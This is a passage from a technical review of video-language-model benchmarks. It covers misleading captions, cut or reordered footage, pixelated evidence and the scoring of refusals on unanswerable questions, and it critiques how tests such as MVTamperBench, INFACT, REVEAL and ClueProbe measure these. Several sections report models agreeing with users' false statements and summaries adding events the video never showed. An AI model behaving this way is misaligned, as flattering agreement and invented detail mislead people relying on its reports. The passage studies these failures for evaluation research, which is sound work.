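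This standard checks whether a model combines its own impressions of the two sources consistently, but not whether those impressions are justified. A model that treats all text as certainly true could meet the standard while following every false caption. To judge whether a model's trust in captions is justified, a tester also needs to know how often captions from that source are correct.

Trusting the caption may be reasonable on some of INFACT's factuality items. If a question asks when archaeologists discovered a site, for example, footage of the site doesn't show the date, so a false date in a caption contradicts the model's background knowledge, not the video. A person who didn't know the date would probably use the caption. This could be one reason captions did more harm on factuality items than on faithfulness items.

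Missing frames create a similar situation. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, tested whether nine open models could identify the order of two brief events after a user had asserted one. When the sampled frames missed the events, a video and its reordered version gave the model identical input, so it had no way to accept true claims more often than false ones. Training a model to distrust users would not help in this case and would make it reject valid corrections. When the frames included both events, five models could identify the order, but four of those five still accepted the user's false claim.

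Cao and colleagues therefore subtract the acceptance rate for false claims from the rate for true ones, so a model that always agrees or never agrees scores zero. The same subtraction on the *VisualTrust* results gives 69 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the caption's answer in 96.8% of cases when it was true and 28.0% when it was false. Gemma-4-26B gets 37 points (97.2% minus 59.9%). The two models follow accurate captions almost equally often, so the difference comes from the false ones.

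### What to tell the model about a caption

A model can also give a caption's answer because it misinterprets which source the question refers to. In one *VisualTrust* case, Gemini 3.5 Flash read the word "Sandhill" on a revolving door but answered with the caption's word, "Welcome", because it interpreted the question as being about the overlaid text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rewriting ambiguous questions. For example, "What is the price?" could refer to a caption, so a clearer question would ask for "the price on the shelf tag". Their questions never mentioned the caption or included an instruction to ignore it.

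To measure how well a model resists false text, rather than how well it guesses the tester's intention, the tester should state where the text came from and what the question is about. For the shop clip, the instruction could be "Someone added the captions after the recording. Answer from what the camera recorded." It shouldn't reveal that a caption is false, because the model could then rule out the option that the caption supports without using the video. Running the test with and without the instruction would show how much of the failure comes from ambiguity.

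The description of the source may change the result. *VisualTrust* doesn't vary it, but *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) does, for news images. A layout in the style of a verified outlet raised the credibility a model gave an item only slightly, to 0.41 on a log-odds scale, while adding the BBC's branding raised it to 5.82. Giving weight to a reliable publisher is sensible, but anyone can copy a logo onto a video, so a test should distinguish a source the tester has confirmed from one that appears only in the picture.

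General prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tried a different answering prompt and a request to review the first answer. These reduced how often the model chose the false caption's option by at most 7.6 percentage points, from starting rates between 34% and 51%. As they describe the prompts, neither included the caption's source, so stating it clearly might work better.

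The most informative design tests each clip in four versions: with no added caption, an irrelevant caption, an accurate caption and a misleading caption. The captions should have the same style, position and timing, and must not cover the evidence. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of adding any text, while comparing the last two shows the effect of the text's content. The tester should report results for each version separately and have people check the misleading version, since INFACT's judges kept the original answer on only about 89% of such items.

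Two details of the input can distort the comparison. If the caption reaches the model as separate text, its position relative to the frames may affect the answer. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tests this effect for conflicts between a description and an image or a speech recording by swapping their positions. If the caption is part of the picture, the tester should check which sampled frames contain the caption and which contain the event. A correct answer doesn't show that the model resisted the caption if no sampled frame contained it, and the model has no visual grounds for rejecting a caption about an event that its frames missed.

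## Cutting, repeating, replacing and reordering footage

An edit can change what a video shows even if every remaining frame is sharp. Some tests of edited footage measure whether a model detects the edit, while others check whether its answers match the footage it received.

### Five one-second edits

Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) built *MVTamperBench* from 3,487 videos in MVBench, which also supplied some of INFACT's questions. They made five versions of each video, 17,435 in all, each with a single edit at the midpoint that affects one second of footage.

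| Edit | What happens to the middle second | What one frame from that point shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | It disappears | Nothing unusual |
| Masking | A black rectangle covers the picture | The rectangle |
| Rotation | The picture turns upside down | An upside-down scene |
| Substitution | A second from another video replaces it | An unrelated scene |
| Repetition | It plays twice | Nothing unusual |

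The test pairs each edited clip with its original. The model must answer yes or no to whether the video shows signs of tampering, "such as corruption, blackouts, rotated frames, repeated frames, or swapped frames". The list doesn't include missing footage, although one of the five edits removes a second of footage.

Agarwal and colleagues' test measures tampering detection, though they call the results a measure of robustness. MVBench includes questions about what happens in each video, but the models did not have to answer them for the edited clips.

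The edits last one second because, in pilot tests, some models' frame sampling could miss shorter edits, and edits longer than three seconds often looked like ordinary scene changes. The 45 models have between 0.5 billion and 90 billion parameters, and all are now at least about two years old.

### How a habit of answering "yes" or "no" affects the score

The benchmark scores each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of edited clips that get a "yes"). With equal numbers of edited and unedited clips, it equals

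$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2r}{1+r+f},$$

where $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of unedited clips that get a "yes".

A model that always answers "yes" has $r = f = 1$ and scores 0.667. One that always answers "no" scores 0, and one that answers by coin flip scores 0.5. None of the three can detect an edit. Any model that answers "yes" equally often for edited and unedited clips scores between 0 and 0.667, depending only on how often it answers "yes".

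| Overall F1 | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 13 | Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
| 0.352 to 0.666 | 11 | Qwen2-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B |
| 0.667 | 3 | Molmo-72B, Video-LLaVA-7B |
| 0.670 to 0.721 | 4 | Phi-3.5-Vision, Aria |
| 0.833 to 0.879 | 14 | InternVL2.5-8B, VILA1.5-40B |

Twenty-seven of the 45 models have scores they could get without detecting any edits. The three models at 0.667 get that score on every type of edit, as would a model that always answers "yes".

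The lowest scores mean that a model almost never says "yes" to an edited clip. Solving the formula for recall gives $r = F_1(1+f)/(2-F_1)$. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 0.009, recall must be between 0.5% and 0.9%, whatever its false-alarm rate $f$. The model may have been unable to detect the edits, or it may have tended to answer "no" to this question, and its F1 score is consistent with either explanation. Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from the same family, scored about 0.60, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.352. The 2B model may have scored highest because it says "yes" more often, and it probably isn't the best of the three at detecting edits.

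The same doubt applies to Agarwal and colleagues' finding that a model's size has a correlation of only 0.05 with its F1. If many of the scores mostly reflect how often a model answers "yes", the correlation is weak evidence about whether larger models are better at detecting edits.

Comparing one model's scores on different edits is more informative, because the unedited clips are the same each time and the false-alarm rate cancels out. Qwen2-VL-72B, at least, responded to the black rectangle in the masked clips. It scored 0.544 on those clips and 0.279 on clips with a dropped second, which means it flagged about 2.3 times as many masked clips.

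The 14 highest scores do require telling edited files from unedited ones, but they barely change from one edit to another. InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.875 on all five edits, and none of the 14 models varied by more than 0.011. A missing second should presumably be harder to detect than a black rectangle, because it leaves no unusual frame and the question doesn't mention it. The edited files may all share another clue, since saving an edited video can slightly change the picture throughout. If the originals weren't re-saved the same way, a model could respond to that difference instead of the edit. Re-saving the originals with the same software, without editing them, would test this.

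The wording of the question also has a large effect. When the models were asked a general question about "any signs of tampering, manipulation, or inconsistency", VILA1.5-40B's score fell from 0.879 to 0.458 and Aria's from 0.721 to 0.151. Asking them to check the video step by step gave almost the same low scores. False alarms alone can't explain the decline, though Agarwal and colleagues attribute it particularly to them. A model that catches every edit scores at least 0.667, even if it also flags every unedited clip. At 0.151, Aria must have missed at least 84% of the edited clips. The high scores therefore apply to a user who already knows what kinds of edits to ask about. A shop manager who asks only whether a clip looks genuine would probably get worse results.

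Scores also varied with the type of video. They were higher on videos that MVBench uses for "episodic reasoning", which come from television shows, than on those it uses for "counterfactual inference". The differences more likely come from the footage itself than from the reasoning that each task requires, because the models answered only the question about tampering. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to the reasoning.

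### Whether the model receives the edited part

A model can't notice an edit that falls between its sampled frames. If it receives $n$ evenly spaced frames from a video of $T$ seconds, the chance that at least one falls within an edit of $s$ seconds at a random point is

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{sn}{T}\right).$$

Sixteen frames sampled evenly from a two-minute video are 7.5 seconds apart, so a one-second edit has about a 13% chance of appearing in one of them. With 32 frames, the chance is about 27%. At one frame per second, the default for Google's Gemini models, the edit would almost always appear.

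This calculation applies to masking, rotation and substitution, which a single frame can reveal. Dropping one second of footage leaves no altered frame to sample. With 16 frames, the only trace would be that two neighbouring frames were filmed about 8.4 seconds apart instead of 7.4. Detecting a repeated second requires frames from both copies, so the model needs roughly one frame per second or more.

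Most of the videos in MVTamperBench are much shorter than two minutes, which makes the edits easier to catch. But the benchmark places every edit at the midpoint, and some systems can miss it every time because of how they sample frames. They divide a video into equal parts and take the middle frame of each. With 16 parts, the video's midpoint falls halfway between two sampled frames. In a 40-second video, those frames are each 1.25 seconds from the midpoint, so the model would never see a one-second edit there. If the edit were placed at random, the model would have a 40% chance of receiving a frame from it.

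Agarwal and colleagues also moved the edit to 25% and 75% of the way through the video. The F1 scores of the eight models they tested changed by less than 0.001. They conclude that the models are insensitive to position, but scores would also stay the same if the edit had little effect on the models' answers. The edit's length mattered more. When it lasted three seconds instead of one, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 0.009 to 0.257, which means it flagged at least 15% of the edited clips. VILA1.5-40B improved only from 0.879 to 0.901.

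Sampling also affects tests of question answering. Suppose a tester cuts the two seconds in which the bottle goes into the bag. If the model receives 16 frames from the one-minute clip, nearly half of such cuts would remove none of those frames. In those cases, the tester could not learn from an unchanged answer how the model responds to missing evidence. A tester should therefore record which frames the model received before and after the edit.

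Newer systems can extract more frames after their first pass through a video. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026) describes a forensic system that does this when it detects possible tampering. In one example, it detected that an object in a person's hand seemed to change at about 0.8 seconds. It extracted frames from around that moment, ran a tool that looks for unusual edges, and then examined a still shorter stretch of video. This reduces the sampling problem, but if none of the first frames looks odd, the system may never examine the part that was altered.

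There seem to be no published MVTamperBench scores for current models. The closest recent evidence comes from the related task of detecting AI-generated video. In *WeVisForensics* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro identified between 87.5% and 99.6% of the generated videos in each of 13 test sets. In one standard set, Qwen3-VL-8B identified 20.7%, Qwen3.5-4B 81.6% and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B only 51.3%. These figures are recall, so a model that called every video generated would score 100%, and Qwen3.5-4B may just give that answer more often. Gemini's figures suggest that the best current models could do much better on MVTamperBench than those of 2024, but cuts may be harder to detect because they can leave no clues, while a generated video can contain clues in every frame.

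### Shuffled and reversed footage in INFACT

INFACT's temporal intervention mode shuffles or reverses a video's frames and then repeats the original question. Yang and colleagues score models in this mode with the Temporal Sensitivity Score (TSS), the share of originally correct answers that a model changes.

| Model | Faithfulness, shuffled | Faithfulness, reversed | Factuality, shuffled | Factuality, reversed |
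|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.581 | 0.492 | 0.741 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.355 | 0.281 | 0.391 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.339 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.248 | 0.289 | 0.231 | 0.254 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.230 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.171 | 0.241 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Tarsier-34B | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
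| PLLaVA-13B | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The four Qwen models are the only open models that score above zero on factuality items. Yang and colleagues suggest that the way these models encode the time of each frame may help. That can't be the whole explanation, because in both generations the smaller model scored higher on these items than the larger one. In a trial with 8 to 32 frames, TSS didn't rise consistently as models received more frames.

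#### Do the zeros show temporal inertia?

Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to "temporal inertia", but giving the same answer to every question would also produce them. They don't discuss this explanation, so what follows is an inference from their description of the questions.

All the order-dependent factuality items ask whether the steps of a procedure are in a logical order, and in some of this category's videos the steps are already scrambled. If half the videos in the test were scrambled, three very different models would score as follows:

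| Model | Steps originally in order | Steps already scrambled | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Right at first, then wrongly keeps "yes" | Wrong from the start, so not counted | 0 |
| Always "no" | Wrong from the start, so not counted | Rightly keeps "no" but gets no credit | 0 |
| Always correct | Rightly changes to "no" | Rightly keeps "no" but gets no credit | 0.5 |

A perfect model would score only 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash's average of 0.719 is well above that, so either most of the videos it originally got right showed the steps in order, or it wrongly changed some correct "no" answers. Yang and colleagues intended the test to include only questions whose original answer becomes wrong after reordering. That would exclude the scrambled videos, but they don't describe removing them.

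If they did remove them, the zeros come from models that answered "yes" both before and after the reordering. Those answers were wrong for the reordered videos, but the models may have been answering "yes" to every question of this kind rather than repeating an earlier judgement about a particular video.

Other results in the paper support the idea of a fixed answer. The eight open models that scored zero changed between 1% and 21% of their correct answers on order-dependent faithfulness items, so most of them respond to order at least occasionally. InternVL3.5-8B also changed 5.5% of its correct answers on questions where frame order was irrelevant. If it had judged each procedure from the footage, shuffling would probably have changed at least a few of those judgments by accident, but none changed.

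Reporting clean accuracy separately for ordered and scrambled procedures would show whether a model always gives the same answer, because such a model would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

Some faithfulness questions may have a similar problem. One type asks whether an action occurs at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or throughout. The answers "middle" and "throughout" remain correct when the video runs backwards, so a model should keep them, but doing so would worsen its TSS unless the testers excluded such questions.

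#### Questions that do not depend on order

Yang and colleagues also report how often answers changed on questions that didn't depend on order, for seven models that showed some response to reordering.

| Model | Correct answers changed, order-dependent questions | Correct answers changed, other questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.0% | 9.0% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.0% | 8.0% | 17.0 |
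| InternVL3.5-8B | 22.5% | 5.5% | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.5% | 4.5% | 16.0 |
| Tarsier-34B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 19.5% | 6.0% | 13.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.0 |

All seven models changed more answers when the order of the footage mattered, so they do use order to some extent. But even Qwen3-VL-8B kept 72% of the answers that reordering should have made wrong.

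These figures probably come from a separate sample of questions. Tarsier-34B's 21.5% is higher than any of its scores in the main results, which would be impossible if both came from the same questions. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be with 200 questions per group. If the groups are that size, the differences have a margin of error of about six to seven points, and the ranking of most of the models is uncertain.

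Order-dependent questions may also be harder, and models are more likely to change an uncertain answer after any alteration. Adding noise to the same order-dependent videos would show how much of the difference has nothing to do with order.

### Five stress tests in REVEAL

TSS gives credit for any new answer, whether or not it is correct. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, avoid this in their reordering test by writing a new answer key. Reordering is part of one of the benchmark's five stress tests:

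- **Camera motion.** The model identifies whether the camera pans left or right, tilts up or down, or zooms in or out. A related task asks whether a car changes lanes.
- **Cross-frame integration.** Each frame becomes four mostly black copies, and each copy shows a different 24 of the picture's 128 vertical strips. To a person watching the video, the strips merge into a scene.
- **Sycophancy.** A user who claims to have studied the video makes a false statement about it, and the model has to agree or disagree.
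- **Language shortcuts.** The model answers questions about the order of steps in a cooking video after the testers have rearranged the steps, blacked out the whole video or replaced it with an unrelated one.
- **Temporal expectations.** The model describes reversed videos, looks for edits, or summarises a video from which a step is missing.

The benchmark covers 12 models, though not every model took every test. The table shows three of them.

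| Test and measure | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion identified | 98% | 24.3% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Correct answers kept when strips are spread over frames | 97% | 11% | 35% | Accuracy below 10% |
| False statements rejected | 89.6% | 78.9% | 48.1% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers, rearranged steps | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Correct answers, blank video | 100% | 9.3% | 56.8% | 15.6% |
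| Correct answers, unrelated video | 96.1% | 72.4% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Picture edits found, such as an added object | 93% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 19.3% |
| Timing edits found, such as cuts and shuffled frames | 97% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Order of events chosen despite a missing step | 82% | 70% | 64% | 32% |

All of these models are at least a generation old, and GPT-5-nano was small even at release. The human results come from smaller sets of similar items, one of which had only 25.

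#### Rearranged, missing and reversed events

The cooking test rearranges the steps in a video, for example from "cut, cook, serve" to "cut, serve, cook". The prompt still suggests the usual order, but the correct answer is the order shown in the rearranged video. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.1% of these questions correctly, while the best of the four open models scored 20.4%.

Across the rearranged, blank and unrelated videos, 56% to 70% of each model's errors were answers that would be right for the usual recipe, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. Models therefore tend to answer based on what normally happens instead of what the video shows. In the shop, such a system might report that the man picked up the bottle before opening his bag, even if the footage showed him opening the bag first.

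Sethuraman and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed a meaningful action from each of 100 videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the visible sequence from four options 70% of the time. When it summarised the videos in its own words, only 38% of its summaries were free of events that the video didn't show, compared with 78% of people's summaries. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be when writing an incident report.

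The search for edits is closer to MVTamperBench, except that the model describes what is wrong instead of only answering yes or no. GPT-4o-mini graded the descriptions and gave partial credit. Larger models found many more of the picture edits. Qwen2.5-VL scored 19.3% on these with 7 billion parameters and 56.2% with 72 billion, but the two versions scored 2.9% and 2.8% on timing edits. In MVTamperBench, by contrast, the best models scored almost equally on cuts and black rectangles. This difference is another reason to suspect that those models were responding to something other than the edits.

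#### Spreading a scene across frames

Masking each frame in strips reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time from 74% to 8%. Part of the loss could come from sampling, because the masking quadruples the number of frames, and a model limited to 64 frames may never receive some parts of the scene.

Sethuraman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which sampling shouldn't matter. They divided a still image into quarters and showed the quarters either as a four-frame video or together in a single frame. Accuracy rose from 40% with separate frames to 76% with a single frame for Gemini, from 4% to 48% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 84% to 96% for people. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference shows that the models have trouble combining details from separate frames. The same weakness could affect a question that requires matching a man's face in one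 frame with the bag he carries in another.

#### Scores below chance

Sethuraman and colleagues take the many below-chance scores as a sign of bias rather than weak perception. The camera-motion scores don't support that interpretation. The test has about 300 clips and six options, so guessing would usually produce a score between 12% and 21%, and the lowest score, 13.7%, is within that range. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly above it, but most of the other models could have been guessing.

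The lane-change task provides better evidence of bias. The published counts imply 200 clips, of which 118 show a lane change. A model that always reported a lane change would have an F1 of 0.74, but the best model scored 0.31. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 24 of the 118 lane changes. The models scored poorly mainly because they rarely answered "yes", as with the lowest scores in MVTamperBench.

In the sycophancy test, ten of the 11 models rejected fewer than half of the false statements. All the statements were false, so a model could score 100% by always disagreeing. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that, without true statements for comparison, they can't fully separate deference to the user from a general habit of agreeing. Subtracting the acceptance rate for false statements from the rate for true ones, as Cao and colleagues do, would help separate the two. Comparing versions of the same model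 is more useful. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the statements before it was trained to follow instructions and 29.1% afterwards.

#### Where information about order is lost

A model might fail to detect reversed footage because its encoder never records the direction of time, or because its language model doesn't use that information. To separate these explanations, Sethuraman and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from those numbers, in this case whether a video was forward or reversed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

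| Part of the model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% |
| Connector | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% |

The encoder recorded some information about direction, but the probes could hardly find it in the later layers of the language model. For camera motion, the probes were only 39.3% accurate in the encoder, compared with 25% for guessing, and were no more accurate at any later stage. Changing only the language model might therefore help with reversed footage, but is unlikely to help much with camera motion.

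Despite this result, the later layers may still carry some information about the direction of time. In the language model, the probes read only the last visual token, and other tokens could hold that information. In INFACT, the same model changed about a quarter of its correct answers to order-dependent questions when the footage ran backwards, but it rarely changed its answers when order was irrelevant, so some information about order must affect its answers. Probes that read all the visual tokens could show how much of this information remains.

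## Hiding the evidence and testing whether the system says it cannot tell

The Resist Rate would count it as a success if a model kept its original "yes" when a grey box hid the bag in the shop clip. But the model would have received the same frames if the box had hidden the man putting the bottle back, so a confident "yes" is a fault here, even when it is true.

Testing for this fault requires an alteration that hides only the evidence in the video and a prompt that allows the model to say it cannot tell.

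### Pixelating the evidence

Hiding the evidence requires knowing where it is. In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people mark it with evidence masks. An evidence mask is the outline of an object that helps to answer the question, traced through the video at six frames per second. For a question about why a person fell, the masks cover both the person and the ladder that slipped. The annotators also marked the relevant time segments.

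To check that the masks covered the right things, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions and pixelated the masked regions until they were unrecognisable. For comparison, they pixelated randomly chosen regions outside the masks.

| Model | Original video | Evidence pixelated | Other regions pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.32% | 61.12% | 76.43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.31% | 58.32% | 73.66% |

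Pixelating the evidence lowered each model's score by 20 to 21 percentage points, while pixelating other regions lowered it by 5 to 6. The difference of about 15 points reflects what was hidden, not pixelation in general. It exceeds the margin of error, which would be about 9 points even without pairing the results. Wang and colleagues describe the comparison regions as random, not as matched in size, so part of the difference could arise because evidence objects tend to be larger.

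Both models still answered about 60% of the questions correctly with the evidence pixelated. Some of those answers were probably guesses based on the options or the surroundings. The masks also follow each object's outline, so a pixelated video can still show a bottle-shaped patch moving towards a bag-shaped patch. The test supports the masks, but it can't show whether either model would have answered that it couldn't tell, because both had to pick an option.

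Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, used a stricter comparison. They trained small models to cite a box and a time span for each step of their reasoning, then blacked out the cited boxes. In a separate run, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. Their measure is

$$\Delta = f_{\text{cited}} - f_{\text{elsewhere}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. On computer-generated clips of colliding objects, the shares were 9.7% and 4.5%. On everyday videos they were 2.3% and 2.1%, so covering the cited boxes made almost no difference.

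The everyday result doesn't mean that the cited objects were irrelevant, because a citation spanned two of the 16 frames, while the object was typically visible in 14. When the researchers covered the object in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they placed the boxes elsewhere. A tester therefore has to hide the evidence wherever it appears. In the striped videos of Sethuraman and colleagues, every hidden strip is visible in a neighbouring frame, so a model should keep its answer.

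### Right answers with the wrong evidence

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could locate the evidence. For 1,298 questions, each model chose an answer, then one of four time segments and one of four outlined regions.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct time segment | Correct region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.2% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
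| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.0% | 58.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.8% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| *Guessing* | *20%* | *25%* | *25%* |

The paper doesn't report how often a correct answer came with the wrong region, but the scores set a minimum. InternVL3.5-8B chose the right region for 27.4% of the questions. Even if it answered all of those correctly, it must have answered at least another 51.6% of the questions correctly while choosing the wrong region, which is about two thirds of its correct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the minimum is 1.5%.

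Choosing the wrong region doesn't prove that a model based its answer on that region, because the models chose regions in a separate step and some may have had trouble with the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at choosing time segments but not much better than guessing at choosing regions.

In another version of the test, models described the evidence in words and a segmentation model turned the descriptions into masks. No general-purpose model scored above 44 out of 100 for its masks. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the descriptions. But in a check on 100 questions, masks made from human-written descriptions scored only 44.7, compared with 25.6 for those made from Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so much of the shortfall must come from the segmentation model. A cited region helps a person check an answer, but a removal test is needed to show whether the answer depended on that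 region.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Evidence can also be lost through frame sampling. *VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sampled long videos at five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames, and annotators wrote a separate correct answer for each level. If the sampled frames didn't show enough to answer the question, the correct response was to abstain, which these papers usually call refusal. At 64 frames, refusal was correct for 38% of the 1,328 questions.

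| Model, 64 frames | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions refused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 71.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.1% | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 61.7% | 19.8% | 45.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 40.8% | 1.0% | 25.5% |

The overall score doesn't show whether a model refuses too much or too little. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5-chat make opposite errors, yet their scores are less than four points apart. A program that refused every question would score 38%, higher than 14 of the 25 models tested. The prompt told the models not to guess. When Yu and colleagues removed that instruction, refusals fell by nearly half for most of the models that had been refusing.

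Ordinary benchmarks encourage this behaviour because they treat a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 0$, as in most benchmarks, any guess is worth making. With $c = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

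A tester could also ask models to state their confidence and treat low-confidence answers as refusals. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 when it received 6 frames instead of about 18, and Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track missing evidence. But the confidence of some answers must have fallen, because the same threshold rejected 46% of answers with 6 frames and 36% with about 18. The extra rejections kept the error rate among accepted answers at 9%.

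### Partial evidence in ClueProbe

Many damaged or incomplete recordings contain clues that fall short of an answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, built the benchmark ClueProbe to test how models respond to them. It has 1,721 questions on 598 silent clips, half filmed in people's homes and half with cameras worn by the people in them. Annotators gave each question one of three labels:

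- **Answerable (661 questions).** The video settles the question.
- **Guessable (429).** The answer isn't visible, but a visible clue narrows it to a few candidates. In one clip, only the neck of an instrument is in view, with fingers pressing the strings, so the reference answers are a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.
- **Unanswerable (631).** Nothing visible favours one answer over another, as when a question asks for the hair colour of the person wearing the camera.

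The gaps in these clips are natural. The target is out of frame, blocked, too small or too blurred to identify, or outside the time the clip covers. Two annotators who independently labelled 60 questions agreed on 57.

Each model answered every question under two prompts. The plain prompt asks for "a brief and direct answer" based only on the video. The three-way prompt allows a direct answer, a guess with clear uncertainty, or the sentence "Cannot be determined from the video."

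A language model then classified each response as an answer, a guess or a refusal before checking the content of the answers and guesses. "A guitar" and "Probably a guitar" have the same content, but only the second is the right type of response to the clip showing the instrument's neck. The scoring model agreed with human labels on the type of 195 out of 200 responses and on the content of 88 out of 95.

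The table shows results for six of the ten models, first under the plain prompt and then under the three-way prompt. A guess counts as appropriate if it expresses uncertainty and fits the clue.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Guessable: appropriate guess | Guessable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 97.7% → 92.4% | 3.3% → 49.8% | 4.0% → 19.6% | 47.9% → 78.0% |
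| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% → 95.7% | 2.1% → 24.3% | 4.3% → 34.8% | 39.4% → 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.4% → 90.8% | 1.6% → 21.3% | 1.9% → 23.8% | 23.4% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.6% → 89.3% | 0.0% → 1.6% | 0.2% → 51.3% | 10.6% → 86.8% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.3% → 81.2% | 0.0% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 59.7% | 3.2% → 87.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 87.9% → 85.3% | 0.0% → 0.9% | 0.7% → 3.3% | 5.0% → 32.6% |

Under the plain prompt, the models stated almost everything as fact. GPT-6.1 Terra's answers fitted the clue on 85.5% of the guessable questions, but very few of those answers expressed uncertainty. When the prompt offered the options of guessing and refusing, GPT-6.1 Terra made appropriate guesses on about half of the guessable questions. Most other models mainly refused more often, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer half of the guessable questions and almost never guessed.

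Prompt wording seems to matter a lot. LLaVA-Video-7B refused 5.1% of ClueProbe's unanswerable questions under the plain prompt and 73.6% under the three-way prompt. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025), telling what appears to be the same model to say when a question was unanswerable, and why, raised its answerability score only from 0.00 to 0.04. The two tests use different questions and scoring, but the three-way prompt also gives the model the exact sentence to refuse with, which may make refusing easier.

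How often a model refuses also depends on why the question is unanswerable. Under the three-way prompt, InternVL3.5-8B refused 56.0% of unanswerable questions when the target was too small or blurred, but only 13.6% when the answer lay before or after the clip. Seven of the eight open models refused least often when the answer fell outside the time the clip covers. A tester who only covers objects with boxes could therefore overestimate how well a model would handle missing footage.

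### Blank, missing and swapped videos

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the video for each of 200 answerable questions with a black clip or an unrelated one. The table compares refusals on these questions with refusals on 100 unanswerable questions that kept their own videos. Again, the first figure is for the plain prompt and the second is for the three-way prompt.

| Model | Blank video | Swapped video | Own video, unanswerable question |
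|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.0% → 100.0% | 58.9% → 95.9% | 40.0% → 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0% → 98.0% | 66.8% → 95.4% | 27.0% → 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5% → 99.5% | 20.3% → 95.9% | 12.1% → 81.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.0% → 85.4% | 0.0% → 88.8% | 3.0% → 85.0% |

Under the plain prompt, VideoLLaMA3-7B never refused a question about a black screen. The two commercial models often refused such questions, but they refused far fewer about ordinary videos that lacked the answer. A blank-screen test can therefore make a model look more careful than it would be with a real recording. The comparison isn't exact, because the last column uses different questions.

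Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the unanswerable questions when it received the videos, but only 5.2% when no video was attached. Removing the file is therefore not a valid substitute for hiding the evidence in a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inspecting a video that lacks the answer triggers the model's refusals.

### Whether models see the evidence but misjudge it

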